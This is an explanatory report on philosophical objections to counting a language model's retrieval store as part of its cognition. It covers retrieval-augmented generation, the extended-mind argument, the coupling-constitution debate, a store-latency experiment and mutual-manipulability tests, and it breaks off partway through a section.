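# Objections to counting a language model's retrieval store as part of its cognition

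## Retrieval systems and the claim that a store can be part of a mind

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many AI systems that use such models also include software that searches a collection of documents or notes outside the network and passes what it finds to the model. Engineers commonly call this collection a memory. Some authors take the term literally and argue that the collection can be part of the system's memory, much as a person's recollections are part of that person's mind. Their argument goes back to a 1998 thought experiment about a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. The main objections to their argument were first raised against the claim that the notebook is part of the man's mind.

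### How a retrieval system answers a question

A language model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Ordinary use does not change them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks of this. The model cannot answer questions about yesterday's news or a client's files, it tends to invent an answer when it lacks one, and it cannot point to the passage that supports a correct answer. Engineers can change the weights through further training, called fine-tuning, but this requires access to the weights and can damage abilities the model already had.

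A model also works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which holds the user's question and can hold other material. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a retrieval store, a collection of texts or records outside the weights, and adds them to the context window before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

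Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a small system called "Digital Andy" to answer questions about the work of Andy Clark, a co-author of both their paper, *ChatGPT, extended*, and the 1998 thought experiment. Its store held 58 of Clark's publications, close to a million words. To follow the steps, suppose a user asks about Clark's cat, Lolo.

Most of the processing happens before the user asks the question. Software splits the publications into 7,931 paragraphs, and a separate model computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, in this case 1,536, that represents the text. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. A database stores each paragraph with its embedding. When the user types the question, the same embedding model computes an embedding for it, and the database returns the twenty paragraphs whose embeddings are nearest. The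 software puts these paragraphs into a prompt with the question and an instruction to use the retrieved information, then sends the prompt to the language model, which writes the reply.

For the question about Lolo, the top-ranked paragraph mentioned the cat by name, and the system used it to answer. With the search switched off, the same model (an OpenAI model from 2023) did not recognise that Clark had a cat. The system failed again when the researchers cut the publications into 1,086 longer sections. The search then fetched five sections, none of which mentioned Lolo, because the embedding of a long passage tends to blur its details. The store contained the sentence about the cat throughout and the weights did not change, so the only difference was what reached the context window.

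The mathematics in the paper by Lewis and colleagues shows how the store and the weights share the work. Write x for the question, y for a possible answer and z for a passage. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer is approximately

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the few passages that score highest. The term p(z | x) measures how well a passage fits the question, and it rises with the match between their embeddings. The term p(y | x, z) comes from the language model, which reads question and passage together and assigns a probability to the answer. The system thus considers an answer once for each passage and lets the better-matched passages count for more. Most later systems do something simpler and place all the passages in one prompt, as Digital Andy does.

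This system, whose store held 21 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia, matched the reference answer on 44.5% of a standard set of factual questions. The best model in the comparison that answered from its weights alone matched 36.6%, though it had 11 billion weights and the text-writing part of the retrieval system had only about 400 million. The smaller model's weights still mattered, because the system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where none of the fetched passages contained it.

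People can also edit a store more directly than they can edit a network's weights. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes external memory of this kind as discrete units that someone can inspect, edit and reorganise. Nobody can find and delete a single sentence in a network's weights in the same way.

Retrieval systems vary in what starts the search and who fills the store. In Digital Andy, surrounding software fetches passages for every question, whether or not the model needs them. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model's output determines, during the task, whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. An agent (a model that software runs in a loop so that it can take a series of actions) may also keep its own notes. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), for example, can record a value from a spreadsheet before it switches to another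 document, and the software can show it the note later. Such notes change what an agent does later without any new training because, as *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) explains, they act through retrieval and leave the weights unchanged.

In this report, "the bare model" means the trained network alone, and "the whole system" means the bare model together with its store, its tools and the software that connects them. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, argues that many imprecise claims about what language models can do come from failing to distinguish the two. If the evidence that "language models can do arithmetic" came from a model connected to a calculator, someone who hears the claim will expect too much of a model without one.

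### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, open with the video game Tetris, in which a player must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. The player can rotate the shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. They cite estimates by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that mental rotation takes about a second and using the button takes about three tenths of a second, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button and screen do the same computational job and seem to differ from the implant only in location, but whether location matters is the point in dispute.

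From such cases they draw what later writers call the parity principle. Suppose that, while a person works on a task, some part of the world functions as a process that everyone would readily count as cognitive if it happened inside the head. Then that part of the world is part of the person's cognitive process. As Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, the principle relies on functionalism, the doctrine that what makes a mental state the kind of state it is are its typical causes and effects.

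The Tetris example concerns a momentary process, but the better-known part of the paper concerns lasting beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, just as people believe countless things they aren't thinking about. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks things up when he needs them. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that his belief was in the notebook.

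An obvious alternative is that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address until he looks, and learns the address by reading it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this takes "one step too many". Otto uses the notebook constantly, so every explanation of his actions would need an extra clause about it, and nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who matches Otto exactly from the skin inwards but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there instead. If the twin's belief explains where he goes, then he and Otto have different beliefs even though their brains are the same.

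Neither consideration forces the conclusion. A tedious explanation can still be correct, and someone who prefers the rival description will say that the twin has the same beliefs as Otto and a notebook with a mistake in it. Clark and Chalmers do establish that the critic must explain the difference between Otto and Inga by more than "one is inside the head". They respond to several candidates. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto's link to his notebook is slow, but an imagined friend of Inga's whose biological memory was just as poorly connected to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs. Otto has to use his eyes, but they answer that calling this perception already assumes the notebook is outside him. Calling it internal traffic, however, assumes that the notebook is part of him.

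They do not think that everything a person consults belongs to the person's mind. To mark out the clear cases they list features of Otto's:

- The notebook is a constant in his life. Where its contents would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
- The information in it is directly available to him without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.

The first three conditions are that the information in Otto's notebook is reliably available, that he can access it easily, and that he automatically endorses it. The fourth is that he consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and that it is in the notebook because he did. Clark and Chalmers consider it arguable whether the fourth condition is necessary, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed it. This condition makes an entry's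 history matter as well as its present role.

Clark and Chalmers offer the list of features as a guide, not a strict definition. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly the word "belief" applies, and in intermediate cases there may be no fact about whether a belief is present. Someone who rarely acts without checking a personal organiser resembles Otto, more so than someone who often answers "I don't know" without opening it.

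### The extended view and the embedded view

Clark and Chalmers defend the extended view, which holds that things outside an agent can be parts of its cognition. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers a more cautious alternative, the embedded view. On this view, cognition relies heavily on outside things, in ways that researchers long overlooked, but it stays inside the agent, which uses those things as aids.

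Rupert imagines a person who wants to speak to a friend in a room where the friend is the only other living thing. The person could build a detailed inner picture of the room and search it for a match with a stored image of the friend. The arrangement of the room lets the person's visual system do much less computation by looking for signs of life instead. A psychologist who ignored the room would misunderstand what goes on in the person's head, but neither fact makes the room part of the person's mind.

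The philosopher Wheeler uses a jigsaw puzzle to contrast the embedded and extended views. People solve jigsaws partly by picking up pieces and trying them. On the embedded view, handling the pieces helps thinking that takes place in the solver. On the extended view, the pieces are part of the physical material of the thinking, just as the neurons are.

Both sides can therefore accept every fact about how much a thinker depends on its surroundings. On either view, Otto cannot find the museum without his notebook. They disagree about which things are parts of the mind and which are aids to it, and each side claims that its own description is more economical. Clark and Chalmers want shorter explanations of what Otto does. Rupert wants to keep the ordinary division between organism and environment, on which much successful psychology rests. He argues that the burden of proof falls on the extended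 view, so the embedded view should be preferred unless the extended view explains something that it cannot.

### What turns on the choice

Digital Andy's store contained a sentence about a cat. The same question about parts and aids has three possible answers here: the model knew about the cat, the whole system knew about it, or the sentence was evidence that the model read when the software supplied it.

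Ordinary technical language blurs the distinction between the bare model and the whole system. Lewis and colleagues call the weights "parametric memory" and the store "non-parametric memory", and they report that replacing the store can update "the models' knowledge". That wording is odd if "the model" means the bare model, since replacing the store doesn't change the network. In the Lolo result, too, the bare model could not produce the fact without the search. A defender of the extended view can more plausibly attribute the knowledge to the whole system, which includes the store and had the fact all along, as Otto had the address. On the embedded view, the retrieved passage is more like a page that someone puts on a reader's desk.

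The extended and embedded views are closest once the passage is in the context window, where the model can use it whatever the store's status. They differ most about the period before retrieval. On the extended view, the whole system can know about the cat before anyone asks, while on the embedded view the fact is still only something the system could find out. The two views also lead to different descriptions of changes to the store. On the extended view, deleting the paragraph would make the system forget, and a false entry would give it a false belief, as with Otto's twin. On the embedded view, the deletion would remove a source the model could consult, and the false entry would leave it with a misleading one.

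Information held in a language model or its retrieval store may not amount to knowledge. A person can learn the capital of France from a language model, but *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that this does not show that the model knows it, since the information might be in the network's internal states without those states being knowledge. This caution applies to weights as much as to stores, so a critic who denies that a stored passage is knowledge has not yet shown that the contents of the weights are any different. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) considers a system that regularly checks sources such as Wikipedia, and observes that any case for ascribing beliefs applies to this larger system rather than to the language model itself. Even then, Shanahan argues, the system does not live as a language user in a world shared with others, which is part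 of what supports talk of belief in humans.

For readers who distrust mental vocabulary here, Smart and colleagues suggest asking whether retrieval is part of an extended *computational* process. This avoids the dispute over what counts as cognition, but it is much easier to accept that a computation includes both a network and a database than that a mind does. A critic of the extended view could therefore accept the computational claim and still deny that the database is part of a mind.

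Everyone agrees that if Otto's notebook is part of anyone's mind, it is part of Otto's, but there is no such agreement about whose mind a language model's retrieval store would be part of. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chalmers has since argued that if these systems have minds, we should not attribute them to the trained model. He prefers to attribute them to a "thread", the series of running copies that successively handle a single conversation, even if they use different hardware or different models.

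Engineers have nonetheless begun to use the 1998 argument. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) argue that a store which answers in about 100 microseconds, fast enough for an agent to read and write it at every step of its reasoning, is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory, and becomes part of it when the surrounding software makes the agent consult it. They regard a networked database a thousand times slower as only something the agent consults. Their claim assumes a functionalist reading of "working memory", but they note that their engineering results do not depend on it. Mainen (2026) goes further in *The Library Theorem* and describes a language model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) take only a practical lesson from Clark and Chalmers, that where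 designers draw the line between agent and environment affects performance. They take no position on what counts as part of the agent.

Critics of the extended view have three main objections that bear on such claims. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, whose case Piredda sets out and disputes, argue that the view's defenders mistake a causal link between two things (coupling) for one being part of the other (constitution). They also hold that cognition requires underived content, which is meaning that does not depend on anyone's convention or interpretation, as the meaning of written words does. The third objection, which does not depend on any theory of meaning, is that cognition belongs to a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms, and that an outside resource does not join the set merely by helping with a task.

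## The charge that coupling is mistaken for constitution

Arguments that a notebook or a retrieval store belongs to a mind usually begin with how closely it interacts with a thinker. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), object that close interaction is never enough to make something part of a mind. They open with a joke in which Clark, asked why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, answers that it was coupled to a mathematician.

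### The inference and the premise it needs

Written out for a language model with a retrieval store, the reasoning they object to runs as follows:

1. A cognitive process takes place when the model answers a question.
2. The store is coupled to that process. It is always available, the system uses it often, and its contents affect the answer.
3. Anything coupled to a cognitive process in this way is part of that process.
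4. Therefore the store is part of a cognitive process.

The objection is to the third line. The conclusion does not follow without that line, and Adams and Aizawa argue that it is false. Many people would also reject the first line for language models, but the objection doesn't depend on that, since it applies just as well to Otto, who certainly thinks.

The critics' main counterexample is the nerve cells that lead to a muscle. These cells are coupled to the muscle, because their signals make it contract, but they are not part of it. The same is true of processes, since nerve endings release a chemical that sets off the contraction, but the release is not part of the contraction. If coupling made one thing part of another, the nerve cells would be part of the muscle and the release would be part of the contraction.

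An earlier chapter by Adams and Aizawa, *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* (2009), adds cases in which the link is tighter or the result is shared. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms and cools, and its bending controls the air conditioner, which changes the room's temperature, but the bending happens only in the strip. A spinning bowling ball and the lane's surface together knock down the pins, but the spin does not extend into the lane. Adams and Aizawa accept that a brain and its tools are jointly responsible for a finished journal article, and even that one causal process may run through all of them, but they deny that this makes the process a single *cognitive* one.

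Adams and Aizawa admit that hardly anyone states the third line outright. They say writers describe at length how a brain and its tools affect each other and then, often in the last sentence, call the whole loop thinking. One of their examples is a 2001 passage in which Clark describes a scholar writing a paper with the help of various media and technologies. They agree with all of it except the end, where Clark identifies the intelligent process with the loop through brain, body and world.

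They accept that cognition could extend beyond the organism, as it might if surgeons could replace the light-sensitive cells of the eye with synthetic ones that worked the same way. They also accept the parity principle, which they take to mean only that whether a process is cognitive does not depend on whether it is inside the head. But they hold that, as a matter of fact, cognition interacts with present-day tools but does not include them.

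### Parts of a system and parts of a process

Calling the store "part" of a model's cognition could mean that it belongs to a cognitive system, or that what happens in it, such as the comparison of embeddings, is itself cognitive processing. These two claims are easy to confuse. Shapiro (2009), reviewing Adams and Aizawa's book *The Bounds of Cognition*, gives special attention to their distinction between them. A blog post, *Extended cognitive processes*, illustrates the distinction with a computer, where the fan is part of the computing system but, unlike the processor, doesn't compute anything. Similarly, it may not be surprising that a person, as a cognitive system, extends into the toes, but it would be surprising if the person's thinking did.

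The claim about systems is easy to establish for a retrieval store but proves little, because the whole system includes the store by definition. If the whole system is a cognitive system, the store and the power supply are both parts of it, at least in the way a fan is part of a computer. This does not make the store a memory or the search an act of remembering. Clark and Chalmers need a stronger claim, because they hold that Otto's belief is in the notebook.

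What counts as a "system" also matters. In a comment under the post, Aizawa says that writers on extended cognition have paid little attention to the distinction between systems and processes. He finds three ideas of a system among them: a set of things that continually change one another, a group of fairly self-contained components that meet at simple interfaces, and whatever satisfies Clark's conditions on availability, access and endorsement. A database that receives a question's embedding and returns twenty paragraphs is a component with a simple interface, but it and the model do not continually change each other unless the model's output changes what the database holds.

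The verb "constitute" has a similar ambiguity, which Aizawa describes in another blog post, *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010). It can mean "make up", as when lime and sand constitute mortar, or "be", as when imports constitute a challenge to local goods. Someone who says that a store "constitutes" memory might therefore mean that it is one ingredient of remembering or that it is a memory, and evidence for the first claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for the second.

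### Clark's reply and the demand for a theory of cognition

Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2010), describes much of the dispute as a failure of communication. Clark answers the joke about the pencil with one about a neuron in V4, an area of the brain that processes visual information. In Clark's joke, the neuron thinks there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to the monkey. This is absurd because neither a neuron nor a whole lobe of the brain is the kind of thing that thinks. But nobody concludes that the neuron plays no part in the monkey's thinking. The pencil's inability to think is therefore no evidence that it couldn't be part of a larger thing that thinks.

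Clark argues that an object by itself is neither cognitive nor noncognitive, and that coupling is supposed to make it a proper part of a cognitive system rather than make it cognitive. He agrees that most couplings do not incorporate an object in this way. The conditions on Otto's notebook were an attempt to separate the couplings that do from those that leave the object as something the system uses. He and Chalmers arrived at the conditions by considering how people talk about beliefs that are not currently in mind but are ready to guide action.

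A critic could reply that only some things are suitable by nature to be parts of a mind. Clark gives two answers. The first is that something must still determine which system a suitable part belongs to, and it is hard to see what could except some form of coupling. In a data centre that holds the stores of a thousand companies, for example, a paragraph belongs to one company's assistant rather than another's because of how the software connects it to that assistant. The second is that a part need not have the properties of the whole. If a moral agent must be able to reason about the good of others, it doesn't follow that every part of the agent must be able to.

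Menary, in the introduction to the 2010 collection *The Extended Mind*, makes the same point with a simple neural network. The input layer is coupled to the next layer. This coupling does not make the input layer part of the next layer, but it helps make both layers parts of one network. Similarly, Piredda notes that nerve and muscle are both parts of a neuromuscular system, although neither is part of the other.

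In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who writes with Aizawa) and Chauncey Maher argue that the fallacy is to infer "X is part of Y" from "X is coupled to Y", whereas defenders of the extended view conclude that X and Y together make up a third thing, Z. They also argue that coupling is only one step in the defenders' argument. The way Otto's notebook interacts with him is meant to show that it does the same job as Inga's memory, and doing that job is what makes it part of his cognitive system.

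This account also explains what is wrong with the pencil example. Someone who works out 2 + 2 mentally and then writes down the answer uses the pencil only to record it. But when someone multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, they rely on the positions of the numerals to reach the answer, so the writing contributes to the calculation.

Clark's reply rebuts the charge of a simple logical blunder, but it does not show that the larger system is *cognitive*, and Adams and Maher concede that coupling cannot show this. In their imaginary example, the body of a bungee jumper named Nat forms a tightly coupled system with the cord, since nobody could explain the movement of one without the other, yet none of Nat's thinking spreads into the cord. The case for extended cognition therefore depends on the premise that the outside resource does the same job as something already accepted as part of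 a mind. Otto's notebook can be compared with ordinary human memory, but a language model's retrieval store has no such obvious counterpart, because people disagree about whether the model's weights or context window are parts of a mind.

Menary explains the disagreement differently. In his view, critics are thinking of one-way influence, as when a diary reminds someone of an appointment, while Clark means continuing influence in both directions, like that between two dancers. This distinction would separate a store that the model only reads from notes that an agent writes, rereads and revises. But two-way influence is not sufficient for constitution either, since the thermostat's strip and the room also influence each other continually.

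Aizawa returned to the dispute in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2010). He grants that both sides recognise the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious, but he thinks defenders underestimate how often those arguments still appear in their own literature. He argues that the way to avoid them is to pay more attention to a plausible theory of what distinguishes cognitive processes from others.

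A claim about how often people reason badly cannot refute Clark's more careful argument, but it applies to anyone who infers directly from "the agent reads this store at every step" that "the store is part of the agent's mind". The demand for a theory is harder to dismiss, but it applies to both sides. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established account of what makes a process cognitive, and their own proposal appeals to underived content and particular kinds of causal process. Clark's standard, which Piredda quotes, is that a process is cognitive if it "supports intelligent behavior", which is broad enough, taken literally, to include the power supply.

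### Whether the distinction can bear the weight

The distinction between causes and constituents seems clear in easy cases. In Adams and Maher's example of a chess game, the board and pieces are constituents, while the pizza the players eat only gives them the energy to move the pieces. But the philosophers Don Ross and James Ladyman argue that mature sciences have no use for the distinction, so it should not limit what cognitive scientists study.

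A 2015 blog post, *The Extended Mind and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, sets out Ross and Ladyman's reasoning. They think the distinction between causing and constituting depends on a common picture of the world as a container full of small objects, each made of smaller ones, that push one another about. They think physics has abandoned this picture. Water is the standard example of constitution because it supposedly just consists of H₂O molecules. On their account, water's wetness and conductivity arise from processes among the molecules that take a short but real time, so water does not have these properties at a single instant, and physicists do not distinguish what constitutes water from what causes it to be as it is.

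Their other example is economics. An economic model separates endogenous variables, which it explains, from exogenous ones, which it takes as given. Economists can draw this line in different places for different purposes, and Ross and Ladyman expect cognitive scientists to do the same. Someone who wants to improve a store's search might treat the language model as given, while someone who studies why a system gives false answers might model the two together, but neither choice would show where a mind ends.

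If they are right, Adams and Aizawa can no longer insist that the store is *really* only a cause, nor can Clark and Chalmers insist that it is really a part, so the extended view gains little. The logical point also still holds in the new vocabulary, because in every such model exogenous variables affect endogenous ones without becoming endogenous.

Kersten (2016), in a commentary on Ross and Ladyman's chapter, disputes the idea that the boundary of cognition is a matter of choice. Kersten considers two ways to solve Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide toy vehicles around a board. One player pictures the board and plans the moves mentally. Another moves a piece, looks at the result and moves again. Kersten first specifies the task, then looks for whatever carries it out, and finds that this includes the board in the second case. The two players do differ in fact, but a defender of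 the embedded view can describe the second as thinking internally and repeatedly consulting the board, and no observation in the example rules that out.

Other philosophers revise the notion of constitution. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* proposes "diachronic constitution", in which the relation unfolds over time. A store that acts on a model over time could then still be a constituent, but the proposal doesn't establish which of the many things that act on a model over time are constituents. Some philosophers of science propose mutual manipulability as a criterion, which requires that changes to the part affect the whole and changes to the whole affect the part.

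Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, accept the distinction between coupling and constitution but accuse the critics of fallacious reasoning. Suppose someone argues that cognition can leave the head by describing a case in which a person's thinking seems to run through a device. A critic who dismisses the case by citing the fallacy has assumed that the device is merely coupled to the thinking, which is the question at issue. They also point out, in a passage that Piredda quotes, that two properties can be distinct even though one guarantees the other. Having kidneys and being a chordate (a member of the group that includes the vertebrates) are different properties, but a law of nature could still ensure that every animal with kidneys is a chordate.

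The nerve and the muscle still show that coupling does not in general guarantee constitution. Lassiter and Kagan leave open that some special form of coupling does, but someone has to identify it. Biologists can check separately for kidneys and for the features of chordates, then see whether they occur together. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a thing is part of a mind without already relying on a view about what minds are. The objection therefore removes one reason to count a store as part of a system's cognition, but it does not give a reason to exclude it.

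Piredda draws a bolder conclusion and recommends that defenders openly accept the step from coupling to constitution. Piredda argues that critics find the step suspicious because they assume the boundary of the individual is fixed in advance. Without that assumption, researchers need another way to decide where a cognitive system ends, and the pattern of coupling is the best guide they have, given a rough idea of what cognition is. Piredda still requires that the coupling be reliable and that the agent produce outputs that return to it as inputs and drive its thinking, as a person's gestures or written words can. By adding these requirements, Piredda concedes that the third line of the original inference is false as it stands.

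### An experiment that varied only the speed of a store

Khan and Lipizzi provide unusually clean evidence of coupling between a language model agent and a store. In their main experiment, an agent processed 24 security alerts over four turns, six in each. Half of them repeated earlier alerts in different words. The language model's context held only the last four exchanges, so earlier alerts dropped out of it. For each alert, the model chose either to investigate it or to skip it as a duplicate. Before each investigation, ordinary code searched the store for a matching investigation and blocked the new one if it found a match.

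These searches could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn. When too little time was left for another search, the code let the remaining investigations through unchecked. Khan and Lipizzi kept this budget fixed and added a delay to every search. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, on five sets of alerts for each delay.

| Added delay per search | Average searches per run that fit the budget | Redundant investigations out of 12 (nano) | Redundant investigations out of 12 (mini) |
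|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

In the last row, the budget was 100 milliseconds and a search takes 110, so the code never searched. The store still held the right records and would have returned them correctly, but it was no use to the agent. The models recognised about five of the twelve duplicates by themselves, and most of the others went through.

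The difference in results between no delay and a 110-millisecond delay is very unlikely to be chance. Ten results, five from each condition, can be divided into two equal groups in 252 ways, and only two of those divisions separate the results as completely as the experiment did, a probability of about 0.008. Since Khan and Lipizzi changed only the speed of the store, they can attribute the difference to it.

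This strongly supports the second line of the inference, that the store is coupled to the process, but gives no support to the third. Suppose a pharmacist has one minute for each prescription and phones a clinic to check it against the patient's records. If the clinic takes two minutes to answer, the pharmacist stops calling and makes more mistakes. The pharmacist's accuracy depends on how quickly the clinic answers, but few people would conclude that the clinic's records are part of the pharmacist's memory. Both the embedded view and the extended view predict this kind of dependence.

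Another of Khan and Lipizzi's results makes it harder to read the numbers as a sign of extended memory. In one condition, the software placed the store's contents in the context window at the start of each turn and did not search again until the next. They contrast this ordinary arrangement with memory "in the loop". The agent made only 0.6 redundant investigations with the smaller model and 0.4 with the larger, which was not statistically distinguishable from the result with the fast store. An agent can thus do nearly as well with a store that it consults once per turn.

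Khan and Lipizzi agree with Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of speed or reliability could show that a store is part of a cognitive process, so they rest their claim on a functionalist premise rather than on their measurements. Engineers already call the context window an agent's working memory because of what it does at each step of reasoning. A store that the agent can read and write within a single step does the same job. If doing that job makes something working memory, the store is working memory too.

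This avoids the fallacy, since the conclusion no longer depends on coupling alone, but the whole dispute is now about whether the "if" is satisfied. Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that arguments from sameness of function either count too much as cognition or reach a deadlock over how finely to describe the function. Khan and Lipizzi's case shows how the deadlock arises. A fast store qualifies as working memory if the term covers whatever holds information and returns it within a step, but not if working memory must also have the attention and rehearsal that psychologists find in humans. Khan and Lipizzi say they claim neither attention nor rehearsal for the store. Engineers call the context window "working memory", but that doesn't settle which description is right.

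Even if the functionalist premise is true, any extended memory in this experiment would belong to the whole system rather than to the bare model. Ordinary code searched the store and blocked the repeats, and Khan and Lipizzi themselves say the store's speed does not change what the model knows.

### If coupling were enough

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* lists cognitive bloat, the charge that the extended view leads to absurdly large minds, among the standard criticisms. Adams and Aizawa argue that if a person always has a rock at hand, uses it often and trusts it completely, then the reasoning they attribute to Clark makes the rock part of the person's memory. Language models provide a more realistic case, since many of them can search the web. If coupling were enough, the web would be part of the memory of every such model, and deleting a popular page would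 make them all forget something at once.

Khan and Lipizzi's emphasis on speed seems to prevent this, since web searches are slow. But what counts as slow on their account depends on how long the agent takes to think. They estimate the number of searches an agent can afford at each step as

f = β/(1 − β) · r/c,

where β is the share of total time that the designer allows for memory, r is the length of a reasoning step and c is the time one search takes. If f is below 1, the agent cannot afford a search at every step. With a tenth of the time for memory and steps of one second, they calculate that an agent can afford about 953 searches per step in a store on the same machine, but only 0.36 in a cloud database. They accept the consequence that a store too slow for one agent can be working memory for an agent that thinks more slowly.

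Suppose a model spends a minute on each step and a web search takes half a second. If a tenth of the time again goes to memory, the formula gives about 13 searches per step, which would make the web eligible as that model's working memory. If the surrounding software also made the system search at every step and act on the results, the web would meet the rest of their criterion too.

Defenders can exclude the web by adding conditions, but some of these conditions also exclude ordinary retrieval stores. Requiring automatic endorsement excludes the web for a system that checks its search results against one another, but not for a system instructed to rely on them. Requiring past conscious endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were unsure about, would exclude nearly all of the web, along with any store that engineers fill with other people's documents, as they did for Digital Andy. Piredda's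 requirement that the agent's own output return to it as input has much the same effect. Notes that an agent writes for itself and later rereads could still meet it, but they are only a small part of what engineers call memory.

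## Testing for constitution by intervening on the store and the model

Adams and Aizawa want a theory of cognition before anyone decides what belongs to a mind. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, proposes doing without one. Biologists regularly use experiments to work out which things are parts of a mechanism and which merely affect it. Kaplan argues that the same kind of experiment could show whether a notebook is part of a person's memory. If so, it could also show whether a retrieval store is part of the mechanism that answers a question.

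### Craver's test and Kaplan's use of it

The test comes from Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, who calls it mutual manipulability. Write ψ for what a whole system does, such as telling vibrations apart by touch, and φ for what a candidate part does, such as the firing of certain neurons. On the reading that Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, give of Craver's account, φ is part of the mechanism for ψ if and only if:

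1. the candidate part and its activity lie within the space and time that the whole and its behaviour occupy;
2. some intervention on φ changes ψ;
3. some intervention on ψ changes φ.

A "bottom-up" experiment changes the part and records the effect on the whole, while a "top-down" experiment changes what the whole is doing and records the effect on the part. Both require an "ideal" intervention, which is roughly one that affects what is measured only through what is changed.

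Kaplan's model case is research on touch. In a 1968 study, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues applied vibrations to monkeys' skin and recorded from neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch. Some neurons fired in time with the vibration, which is the top-down result. In 1998 another group trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical pulses applied directly to those neurons. The monkeys judged as well as before, which is the bottom-up result.

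Each kind of experiment rules out things that the other would not. Doubling the force of gravity changes how accurately people reach for a target, but reaching does not change gravity, so gravity is only a background condition. Blood flow in a brain region rises when someone performs a task, but slightly later than the neural activity. Kaplan argues that suppressing only this late rise would not affect performance, so it is a by-product.

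Kaplan then applies the test to things outside the body. A gecko clings to a wall through weak forces between the hairs on its feet and the surface, and changing the surface changes the strength of its grip. But gripping has no effect on the wall, so Kaplan classes the wall as a background condition. A bluefin tuna swims much faster than its muscles alone should allow, partly because it creates swirls of water with its tail and then exploits them. Removing the swirls would slow the fish, and its swimming produces them, so they pass the test and count as parts of the mechanism. A large ocean current fails the test because the tuna cannot change it.

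Otto's notebook provisionally passes the test. Changing an address in it would send him to a different street, and Kaplan expects that giving Otto a memory task would lead him to rewrite some entries. Both experiments are hypothetical, because Otto is imaginary.

Kaplan offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so something that fails it might still be a part. Yet Kaplan excludes the gecko's wall because it fails. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, add that a merely sufficient condition would favour the extended view, since its critics could never use a failure as evidence. They read Craver's condition as necessary too. But in the passage that Baumgartner and Gebharter quote, Craver counts a component as relevant if influence runs in both directions and as irrelevant if it runs in neither, which leaves the one-way cases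 open.

### Editing a passage and changing the question

Digital Andy, the system that answers questions about Clark's work, is a convenient case for the test. Let ψ be the whole system's answering of questions. Suppose an engineer edits the paragraph that mentions Clark's cat, Lolo, to describe Lolo as a tortoise. The engineer then asks who Lolo is, using the same question, instructions and weights as before the edit. If the system now answers that Lolo is a tortoise, the change to the store has changed ψ.

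A careful version of this test needs two controls. A language model's replies can vary from run to run, so the engineer should ask the question many times before and after the edit and compare how often each answer appears. The engineer should also edit a paragraph that the search does not return for this question. If that edit changes the answer too, something other than the retrieved passage is responsible.

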